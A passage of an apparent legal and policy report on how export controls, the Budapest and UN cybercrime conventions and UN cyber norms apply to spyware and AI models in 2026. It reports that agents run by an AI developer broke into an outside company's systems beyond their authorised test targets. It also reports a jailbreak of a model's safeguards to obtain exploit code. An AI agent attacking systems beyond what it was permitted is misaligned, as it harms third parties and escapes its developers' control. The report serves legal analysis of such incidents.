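A company can also stay where it is and sell through someone else. *Mythical Beasts*, a March 2026 Atlantic Council study of exploit brokers and spyware resellers, reports that the Israeli spyware company QuaDream set up a reseller called InReach in 2017 to sell its products outside Israel and bypass the EU's dual-use rules. In 2021, Bangladesh bought surveillance technology that had passed from a reseller in the Intellexa group, which makes the Predator spyware, to a Swiss company operating out of the British Virgin Islands. Each resale makes it harder for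 a licensing officer to learn who the final customer is.

Some of the study's examples don't count against export controls. Bangladesh bought Israeli equipment through Hungarian and Thai resellers in 2018 to get round its own ban on trade with Israel. The Italian company RCS Lab was reselling Hacking Team's spyware to Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan as early as 2012, before the control list had entries for intrusion software. Resellers clearly help companies avoid controls, but they would be in business even without the controls.

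Middlemen also make hacking tools more expensive. Industry participants told the Atlantic Council that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15% to the price of an exploit, and one reseller charged Poland's anti-corruption agency nearly $1.5 million on top of the cost of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware. The Atlantic Council's study concludes that such mark-ups make the best tools too expensive for smaller states. If export controls push sellers towards middlemen, the controls may limit the trade a little even when sellers evade them. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes largely from anonymous interviews.

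Export controls do little about governments that misuse spyware at home. A European Parliament inquiry reported in 2023 that several EU states had used Pegasus spyware in breach of EU law. Companies generally don't need a licence to move listed spyware between EU countries, because the EU left it off the shorter control list for transfers within the bloc.

In 2021, the EU tried to fill some gaps with a catch-all control for unlisted surveillance tools that buyers may use for repression or serious human rights violations. By March 2026, Bromley and Brockmann had found no report of any member state or company invoking it. Britain has had more success with a broader control on sales to the military, police and intelligence services of embargoed countries and China. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had used it to catch several types of surveillance technology.

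Some sellers no longer need to export a program. A hacker for hire can break into a target's computer and send the client only the stolen data, which is not on the control list. A spyware company can keep its software on its own server and let a foreign police force operate it through a browser. Bromley and Brockmann report that governments disagree about whether using software remotely, without downloading it, counts as an export.

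## Do export controls reach AI models?

The disagreement over remote use matters more for AI than it did for spyware, because most people who use the leading models never receive a copy. But none of the four regimes has a list entry for AI models, so officials must first fit them into definitions written for other products.

### Software, technology or neither?

SIPRI considers the parts of an AI system separately. A learning algorithm is the procedure a computer follows to adjust a model during training. Developers use much the same algorithms for translating documents as for spotting tanks, so in most cases an algorithm would not be "required" for any listed item. Most learning algorithms are also already public.

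Raw training data rarely qualifies either, but the way people select and label it begins to show what they want the model to do. For example, if a contractor outlines every air-defence radar in a collection of aerial photographs to train the guidance system of a listed missile, the labelled set could count as controlled technology. SIPRI notes that arms makers often commission their own data sets, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

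A trained model is harder to classify. The lists give "models" as an example of technology, and SIPRI thinks this could conceivably cover them. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the word has been in the American definition since at least 1996, so the drafters can hardly have meant trained AI models. The definition of software also fits poorly, because a model's weights are numbers and a separate program supplies the instructions for using them.

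Whether a model counts as software or technology often makes no difference, since either way the need for a licence usually depends on a link to a listed item. An arms company that trains a model to steer a listed missile will probably need a licence to export the model, but the maker of a general chatbot probably will not. The distinction matters more for exemptions. The exemption for basic research can apply only to technology, and the one for mass-market products only to software. SIPRI reports that many states are unsure how to apply the rules. It also warns that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

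### A general model and one tuned for hacking

The Wassenaar list's entries on intrusion software come closest to covering AI hacking. The list does not control intrusion software itself, so if a general model can draft letters, translate and write working exploits, the exploits matter less than whether the developer "specially designed or modified" the model to generate them. Most licensing officers would probably not treat such a model as controlled, because the developer also built it for thousands of other purposes. The American definition of "specially designed" excludes software that its maker developed for general purposes.

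Suppose a contractor takes an open-weight model, retrains it on a large collection of exploits, and sells it privately to a foreign police force as a tool for writing phone spyware. The contractor probably needs a licence, because it has specially modified the model to generate intrusion software. Yet the retrained model may be worse at hacking than a newer general model that needs no licence. The entry depends on what the developer was trying to make, not on capability alone.

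Defensive models are harder to classify. A model tuned to find flaws and suggest repairs doesn't necessarily generate intrusion software, but engineers often want it to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Relaxing a model's safeguards raises another difficulty. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. An official couldn't tell from the shared model alone which product was "specially designed" for anything. If relaxing the safeguards counts as a modification, Mythos might need a licence when Fable doesn't, but the definition doesn't make clear whether it counts.

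The program around a model can be easier to classify than the model itself. ARTEX, for example, is designed to find and exploit weaknesses. Its free code was exempt because it was public, but a company selling a closed commercial edition might need a licence if the government applies the entries to penetration testing tools. The entries would still not cover the general models that ARTEX connects to.

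### What individual governments have listed

In January 2020, the United States added one narrow type of AI software to its own control list. The entry covered software specially designed to train a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, to recognise objects in satellite images and three-dimensional scans. The software also needed several other features, such as an interface for marking examples of the object. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

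The Commerce Department used a temporary category in which a listing lapses after a year unless officials renew it. The category gives the United States time to propose the same control to an international export control regime. The department renewed the listing, but Wassenaar's members did not adopt the control, so it remained temporary and bound only those subject to American rules.

China restricts technology exports through a catalogue that bans some transfers and requires licences for others. In August 2020, it added technology for personalised recommendations and for AI interfaces such as speech recognition. The United States was then pressing ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business, and the change gave Beijing a say over whether the recommendation algorithm could be included in the sale. The catalogue describes technologies by what they do and sets no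 computing threshold. Beijing has not used it to stop Chinese companies from publishing capable models such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The United States tried a much broader control in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. Engineers usually estimate the total as:

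training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weight. A model with 1 trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

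Some models use only some of their weights on each token, and the estimate counts only those weights. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion on each token. By this estimate, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold.

The rule exempted published weights, whatever their size. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, so the threshold for control would have risen as open models improved. Companies based in the United States and eighteen close allies could generally receive controlled weights without a licence.

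According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), exporters generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the whole rule. It never enforced entry 4E091. In June 2026, when the entry was still in the regulations, the Commerce Department instead used a private letter to restrict two AI models. National Law Review (2026) reports that the administration formally removed the entry in November 2026.

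### The letters to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their report reached the government. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, Axios, 2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

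On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice that a single company needs a licence for specified exports. He required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply.

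Lutnick cited two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second, in the export regulations, covers items at risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too, although the order did not apply to them.

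The Commerce Department lifted the controls in stages. In a letter of 26 June, it let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The restrictions on Fable stayed in place. Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, though Mythos still only to approved organisations. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

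Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's legal powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. As a result, no judge decided whether the order was lawful.

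### Did Anthropic export anything?

Under the American rule on sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the country, only a "release" of controlled technology or source code counts as an export. If the weights were controlled, the rule would probably have covered Anthropic's foreign engineers who worked directly with them. But an ordinary customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses that the customer never sees the weights, the source code or the model's internal design.

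The Bureau of Industry and Security had consistently treated remote use of software on a cloud provider's servers as a service, with no export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions to this effect from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the Bureau's website. In 2016, the Bureau added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything.

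The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities from its answers. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with great effort, yet showing object code to a foreign national in the United States is not an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should lead to stricter treatment of a model's answers.

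Congress also seems to have thought that the department lacked this power. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau control remote access to listed technology. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the bill would hardly have been necessary if the Bureau already had that power under existing law. He found the order's legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before the letter became public. The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary users, based on the legal texts.

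### Was the order justified?

The government defended the order on grounds of risk and speed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Fable could be used as a cyber weapon if its safeguards were bypassed, and called the order a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A public rule would have taken much longer than a letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks". He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

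Anthropic disputed the danger. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. These are the company's own tests, but they address a question that two Democrats and two Republicans put to Lutnick on 18 June: whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The four also asked whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technologies. If it had not, they asked what authority it had to bypass that process.

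Other critics worried about the effect on buyers and defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. William Reinsch, a former head of American export administration, argued in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push foreign customers towards rival suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own alternatives. He thought overly loose controls were also dangerous, and offered no clean solution.

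The letter seems to have worked better as a threat than as a system for deciding which foreigners should have access. In response, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised officials earlier access to powerful models. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process for sharing models before release, which President Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June.

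### Controlling the chips instead

The Bureau of Industry and Security took a different approach to remote use on 19 November 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that companies based in China have needed a licence for advanced American chips since 2023, even at their foreign offices. But many could still rent computing time in somebody else's data centre. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places count too.

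The unit multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives roughly 15,800 units per chip, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of top speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in entry 4E091. The rule therefore applies to far less computing power than training the largest models requires, but smaller groups of chips can still run existing models.

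The rule counts chips at connected sites together, so a data centre operator cannot avoid it by dividing them between sites. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the supplier must ask for the data centre's checks on its customers, and if the centre won't provide enough information, the Bureau will presume that the supplier knew about the restricted use. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. Data centres that were providing this much computing power to such companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content can qualify for an exemption.

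This design avoids much of the argument over whether remote use is an export. The chips are already listed items, and the Bureau controls where they go and what the data centre does with them. The Bureau doesn't require a licence for each foreigner who uses a hosted model, but it says a licence may be needed when the data centre's customer is a company from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

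### When the answer itself is controlled

A company can also export information through a hosted model's answers, even if the model's weights stay where they are. Suppose a user in Shanghai asks an American model how to get past the defences of a particular router, and the model works out an unpublished method. Technology for developing intrusion software is on the list, and the answer may qualify. If it does, whether the company needed a licence would depend on details such as who the user was.

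Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes an experiment in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers for information about several categories of military equipment. An experienced export control specialist thought that every model had, in at least one category, produced information the law would probably restrict. The testers used plain questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check the answers, so the test shows that the legal problem exists but not how useful the answers would be to a weapons maker.

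The Institute argues that the company providing the model is probably the exporter, because it decides who gets access. It could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model. An answer that repeats a public web page is exempt, but a new method the model has pieced together from scattered sources may not be exempt, and sending it to one user doesn't count as publishing it.

Companies can't easily comply. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, while a model answers within seconds. The decision can also depend on the reader's nationality, and users can lie about where they are. Blocking every doubtful subject would make the model much less useful to ordinary engineers. The Institute wants regulators to issue guidance and focus on the most dangerous subjects.

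### Verdicts on the four test cases

Export controls can cover transfers of model weights, but at present they miss most models. A developer that copies a general model's private weights from California to a data centre abroad needs no licence under the Wassenaar list, and the United States has no standing entry for weights now that 4E091 is gone. The developer might need a licence if it had tuned the model to produce intrusion software, or if the recipient had links to a weapons programme. The Commerce Department could also send another letter, which would have a stronger legal basis than the one in June because this time a file would leave the country.

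Remote access to AI models is mostly uncontrolled. The United States claimed the power to license it for eighteen days and has not given up the claim, but the Bureau's own published opinions suggest otherwise. Particular answers from a model may still need a licence, and the chip rule may limit some hosted services for Chinese companies.

Published model weights are generally exempt from export controls, provided the developer lets anyone pass them on, even if the model is tuned for hacking. To stop a release, a government would have to act before the developer published the weights, and it would need a legal basis other than the ordinary control-list entries.

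Export controls do not cover an attack that AI agents carry out without instruction. OpenAI did not supply a model to anyone when its agents broke into Hugging Face. An exploit that an agent sends to a foreign server is itself intrusion software, which needs no licence. Licensing also depends on the exporter knowing what it is about to send, and OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack nine days after the attack began in earnest.

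## What do cybercrime treaties prohibit in the making and supply of malicious software?

Two treaties require states to criminalize the supply of malicious programs: the Budapest Convention, in force since 2004, and the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which does not yet have enough ratifications to take effect. Neither relies on a list of items, and supply can be a crime even if the program never crosses a border. A prosecutor has to show the program's main purpose and what the supplier intended people to do with it.

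### What a prosecutor must prove

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) reprints the Budapest treaty with a report explaining what its drafters meant. Article 6, "Misuse of devices", applies to anyone who produces, sells, imports, distributes or otherwise makes available a program built for certain crimes. Making a program available includes putting it online for others to use, and can include compiling links to it. The article applies even if the supplier charges nothing and nobody has been attacked yet. The drafters wanted to stop a black market in hacking tools at its source, and cited a 1929 treaty on counterfeit money as a precedent.

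The program must be "designed or adapted primarily" for one of four offences: breaking into a computer system, intercepting private transmissions, damaging data, or seriously disrupting a system. The drafters argued at length over this phrase. They rejected covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, because prosecutors could hardly ever have proved a case, and covering every program, because guilt would then have depended on intent alone. They expected the word "primarily" to exclude most dual-use tools.

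The supplier must also intend that someone use the program for one of the four offences. Suspecting that a few customers are criminals is probably not enough. The supplier must act "without right" too, meaning without permission or another legal justification. The article exempts work done for "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". ARTEX's developer might be able to rely on that exemption, but someone who resold the tool to a gang to rob banks could not.

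Article 11 of the UN convention closely follows Article 6 (Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025). Both articles also cover stolen passwords and make it an offence to possess a hacking program with criminal intent.

A state can join either treaty and opt out of most of the article. It must keep only the ban on supplying passwords and similar credentials, so it could lawfully leave the sale of malware unpunished. Azerbaijan has used part of this freedom under the UN convention. It will treat minor cases as lesser violations and prosecute only where serious harm results, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*.

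Neither treaty mentions AI models, but the treaties' wording fits them better than that of the export lists. Article 6 covers any "device, including a computer program", and the drafters used technology-neutral language so that the offences would apply to later inventions. A working chatbot almost certainly counts as a device. It is less clear whether a file of weights with no program to run it does, though a court could probably treat it as part of one.

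### Three suppliers

Suppose a man retrains an open-weight model to write ransomware and scam messages, then sells subscriptions to it on a criminal forum. The ransomware makes him fairly easy to prosecute, because he adapted the model for attacks and his advertisements are evidence of his intent. It probably doesn't matter that subscribers use the model on his server and never receive a copy, because he has still made it available to them.

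The scam messages are harder to prosecute as a supply offence, since fraud is not one of the four offences Article 6 covers. The UN convention's fraud offence is broader than Budapest's and includes tricking a person online into handing over money, but its article on misuse of devices does not cover tools for that offence either. If the man's chatbot wrote only fake investment offers, a prosecutor would probably have to charge him with helping his customers commit fraud, which usually means finding a fraud they committed. Messages that trick people into revealing passwords are different, because they help the sender break into accounts. If a chatbot does all of these things, a court would have to decide whether hacking was its main purpose.

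The second supplier is a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot. One of its customers gets the chatbot to write ransomware and uses it against a hospital. The customer has produced a malicious program and attacked a computer system, so he is guilty of several offences. The company's model was not designed primarily for crime. One could argue that the company produced the ransomware, which was designed primarily for crime, but the company did not intend the attack.

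The company would not be guilty of aiding the customer either, because the Budapest Convention requires a helper to intend the crime. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives the example of an internet provider that unknowingly carries malicious code, and concludes that providers have no duty to monitor content to avoid criminal liability. An AI company that writes the code is more involved than a provider that carries it, but the same intent rule applies. The case is harder if the company learns what a customer is doing and keeps serving him. Knowledge alone doesn't seem to be enough to make it guilty under the treaty, although some national laws on aiding crime are stricter.

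The third supplier publishes a model's weights. Export controls generally exempt published software, but publishing it can be a crime under Article 6. The publisher of a general model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro faces little risk, because the model has many lawful uses and the publisher would have to intend that people hack with it. The risk is greater for someone who retrains a model for hacking and publishes it. He has probably committed the offence if he posts it on a criminal forum with advice on choosing victims, but probably not if he posts the same weights on a research site for authorised testers, even though criminals can download them there just as easily.

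### An attack that nobody ordered

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computers without permission. A person who did that deliberately would have committed illegal access, the most basic offence in both treaties. But a court cannot convict an AI agent, and no human at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in. The misuse-of-devices articles are also hard to apply, because OpenAI meant its agents to attack practice targets that it controlled, which looks like authorised testing.

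A prosecutor might have more success arguing about the word "intentionally", which the drafters of the Budapest Convention left each country to interpret. In German law, for example, a person who foresees a harmful result and accepts it can count as having intended it. A developer who knew that its agents were attacking outside systems and let them continue could meet that standard. OpenAI's missed warnings look more like carelessness, which the hacking offences do not punish.

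Article 12 of the Budapest Convention requires countries to hold a company liable if someone in a leading position, such as a director, commits one of the treaty's offences for the company's benefit. The company must also be liable if poor supervision by such a person allowed an employee to commit an offence for its benefit. The penalties can be criminal, civil or administrative, but they must include the possibility of a fine or other payment.

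The supervision rule does not easily fit a company that lost control of its AI agents, because the treaty requires the offender to be a "natural person", a human being. Where the explanatory report refers to crimes by "an employee or agent", "agent" means someone who acts on the company's behalf. The offence must also benefit the company, and it is hard to see what OpenAI gained from the intrusion. The rule does not apply when a customer uses a company's model to commit a crime, because the customer is not acting under the company's authority.

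Article 18 of the UN convention requires states to hold companies liable for taking part in the convention's offences, but has no separate rule on poor supervision. It leaves much to national law. Vietnam, for example, has declared that companies will face criminal liability only where its criminal code provides for it.

States can criminalise more than either treaty requires. The Budapest Convention's drafters described its list of offences as a minimum, so a parliament could make it a crime to release an AI agent through gross negligence, though other countries would not have to do the same.

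### Which states have joined

The Budapest Convention has about 80 parties, including the United States and most of Europe, but not Russia or China. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, but countries outside Europe can also join. Such a country needs an invitation if it did not help draft the treaty, and every existing party entitled to a vote must agree to the invitation.

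The UN convention is open to every state. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United Nations Treaty Collection listed 79 signatories and three parties in July 2026. Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a log on the Dutch government's website, records two more signatures later that month and 14 in September, including those of India, Indonesia and the Netherlands. That brings the total to 95 signatories, counting the EU. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026), an article in a Dominican newspaper, gave the same total on 6 November.

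Signing the convention does not oblige a state to change its criminal law. The convention enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it. Even if the other 37 ratifications came in December 2026, it would not enter into force before March 2027. States can sign until 31 December 2026. After that, they can join by acceding, which replaces signing and ratifying.

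The United States did not sign the UN convention in Hanoi. A State Department spokesperson told The Record at the time that it "continues to review the treaty", and the Dutch log shows no American signature through September 2026. American companies develop many of the leading AI models, but they already operate under the Budapest Convention's rules at home. The UN convention would change more in countries that have never joined the Budapest Convention, such as Vietnam.

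### Objections from free-speech groups and researchers

Free-speech groups mainly object to the UN convention's rules on sharing evidence. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, points out in *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills* that governments can request data about people accused of any "serious" crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries that includes criticising the government. The request can be secret, so the person may never learn of it. FIRE fears that governments will lengthen sentences for speech offences to qualify for foreign help. It cites a Malaysian bill that would punish some deceptive computer-generated content with up to seven years in prison. The campaign group Article 19 says the bill could apply to satire.

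The UN convention includes safeguards. Under Article 6, nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights, explicitly including freedom of expression. Diario Libre also cites requirements for supervision, clear limits on investigators' powers, and effective remedies. How well these safeguards work depends on the courts that apply them, and the signatories include Iran and North Korea.

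The Budapest Convention also allows police to collect electronic evidence of any crime, without a four-year minimum. Unlike parties to the UN convention, however, its parties can keep out governments they distrust. FIRE's objection is therefore strongest when it is about who will use the rules. It is much weaker against the ban on supplying malware, since few people defend supplying it.

A security researcher who enters a hospital's computer system without permission may have committed illegal access, even if she only finds a flaw and reports it. The exemption for authorised testing doesn't cover her. The Budapest drafters acknowledged that some hacking had exposed weaknesses in security. They still thought that unauthorised entry should in principle be illegal, but they allowed states to require something more, such as dishonest intent. The UN convention allows this too, and Azerbaijan has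 added such a requirement. Whether the researcher has broken the law therefore depends on the country. She is safer if she only publishes a tool for finding the flaw, since a prosecutor would have to prove that she wanted people to commit crimes with it.

### How the treaties can grow

Amending the Budapest Convention is very difficult. Any party can propose a change, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers can adopt it, but it takes effect only after every party accepts it.

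A protocol is easier, because it is a separate agreement that binds only the states that join it. The first, from 2003, deals with racist material online, a subject the drafters had left out of the main treaty after some delegations objected on free-speech grounds. The second, on sharing electronic evidence, opened for signature in May 2022. Four years later, the parties' committee was still urging states to ratify it "so that its tools become available to practitioners", according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026).

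The committee can act faster through guidance notes, which record how the parties understand the existing text. In 2006 it agreed that a smartphone counts as a "computer system", and it later recorded this in a note. It had adopted 14 notes by the time it drafted its plan for 2026 and 2027. The committee could use a note to state that "device" includes model weights, but not to make carelessness an offence or to treat an AI agent as a natural person.

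In June 2026, the committee and another Council of Europe committee issued a statement, *Creating, altering and distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material is criminalised*, which applied existing offences to AI-generated images without changing any treaty. A working group has also been studying crimes committed against AI systems or with them, and whether current law covers these crimes. Its terms of reference list guidance notes as a possible result. The committee asked for the final study at its meeting on 12 and 13 October 2026. Lack of money may limit further work, because the project that pays for much of the committee's work is funded only until January 2027.

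Once the UN convention is in force, a Conference of the States Parties will review how states apply it. The conference can adopt supplementary protocols after the convention has 60 parties, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. The General Assembly has also told the committee that negotiated the convention to start work on a protocol covering further offences two years after the convention's adoption. That committee spent its January 2026 session in Vienna on the conference's rules of procedure. AI has no agenda item of its own there, although a state could propose an AI offence when the protocol talks begin.

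### How the four test cases come out

Transferring a model's weights is lawful under both treaties unless the model is mainly a hacking tool and the sender intends it to be used for hacking. A developer commits no offence by copying a general model to its own data centre abroad. Sending a model retrained for hacking to a ransomware gang is probably an offence, whether or not the gang is in another country.

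When people use an AI model by *remote access*, the treaties cover a customer who commits a crime with it and a seller who runs a chatbot for criminals, but not a company that offers a general-purpose model and fails to notice the misuse.

*Open release* of a general-purpose model is also lawful. Publishing a model built for hacking can be a crime, but only if a prosecutor can prove the publisher's intent. Cybercrime treaties still restrict such publication more than export controls do.

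An attack that no human ordered will usually leave nobody to convict under either treaty, but the Budapest Convention can still help investigators find out what happened. The victim's country seldom knows at first whether a human ordered the attack, so its police can open a case for illegal access and ask another party to the convention to preserve the logs before someone deletes them.

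## What have states promised about cyber tools without a treaty?

If an AI agent attacks a foreign computer and no human meant it to, a court may be unable to convict anyone. The victim's government can still ask what the agent's home country did about the attack, and every UN member has committed to voluntary norms relevant to that question. A smaller group of states has made more detailed promises about commercial hacking tools. In November 2026, 14 governments also endorsed guidelines for the companies that make and sell these tools.

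### The eleven UN norms

In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly endorsed them. The norms are voluntary, but states also accept that existing international law, which is binding, applies to what they do online.

Three of the norms are about restraint. A state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful cyber acts, should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, and should not attack the emergency teams that deal with cyber incidents.

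The other eight describe what a state should do. It should cooperate with other states on security, weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident, and help other countries pursue criminals and terrorists. It should respect human rights online. It should protect its own critical infrastructure and respond to requests for help from states whose infrastructure is under attack. It should keep supply chains secure, try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, and encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly.

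### When an AI company's agents attack a system abroad

The norm on territory applies only to what a state "knowingly" allows, and a later group of UN experts wrote in 2021 that states need not monitor everything that happens on their networks. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Lyon rather than Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the intrusion, and the United States could hardly have known about the attack before OpenAI did, so the American government would have broken no promise during those nine days.

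Once the United States knew about the activity, it should have taken reasonable steps, within its means, to investigate and end it, as the 2021 experts expected of states. American officials might have checked that OpenAI had shut the agents down, and they might have told the French what data the agents had taken.

The words "internationally wrongful act" may excuse the United States altogether. An act is internationally wrongful only if a state is responsible for it and it breaches that state's obligations under international law. A private company's runaway test probably doesn't qualify. Some lawyers read the norm more broadly, as covering anything that would be wrongful if a state did it. They can cite the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters. The court found that Albania must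 have known about the mines and had given no warning, though it didn't find that Albania had laid them. Governments disagree on whether the same duty binds them in cyberspace. The broad reading seems better, because the narrow one wouldn't cover attacks by ransomware gangs either.

A government can act only if somebody tells it about the attack, and the norms place no duty on companies. Britain has started to look at this problem. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government announced on 12 October that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents. The government will also look at how to identify and report near misses.

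The norm on malicious tools is harder to apply. The experts did not define "malicious", and the word does not easily describe a general-purpose model. It better describes the exploits that agents write during an attack, but a state only has to "seek" to prevent their spread. Requiring developers to isolate their test systems and guard their model weights would probably count as a reasonable attempt.

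If the agents got in through a zero-day flaw, the norm on vulnerabilities would also apply. Under that norm, the United States should encourage OpenAI to report the flaw to the software's maker, and should share what it knows about fixes. But governments keep some flaws secret so that their own spies can use them, and the norm does not clearly forbid this.

### The UN's new forum

Since 2026, UN members have discussed these norms in a body called the Global Mechanism. *Всемирный механизм в действии*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the General Assembly created it in late 2025 to succeed a temporary group of experts that dated from 2004 and a temporary working group, open to all states, that began in 2019. Russia had proposed both groups. The new body is permanent and decides by consensus. Its agenda covers threats, norms, international law, help for countries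 with weak defences, and confidence-building measures, such as a directory of officials whom other governments can contact during an incident.

Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, chaired the mechanism's first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the two thematic groups that will do the detailed work. Australia and Egypt lead the first, on emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the second, on the basic skills and institutions countries need to protect that infrastructure. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among the states that wanted members, rather than the chair, to choose the groups' leaders. López was still sending out guiding questions for the groups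 in mid-November.

The first group is the natural place to discuss AI attacks, but its focus on critical infrastructure could exclude some of them. An attack on Hugging Face, for example, might not qualify, because few governments would class the company as critical infrastructure alongside hospitals and power stations.

States talked about AI a good deal in July. France, Japan, Brazil and others described it as a force multiplier that finds vulnerabilities automatically, speeds up attacks, makes phishing more convincing and helps attackers with few resources. Some delegations asked the mechanism not to duplicate work on AI governance elsewhere in the UN. UNIDIR used AI tools to prepare its summary of the debate and warns that it may contain errors, but readers can check it against the speeches it links to. The summary describes AI as a tool that human attackers use. The debate opened on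 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, so delegates had probably written their speeches without knowing that an AI system could start an attack by itself.

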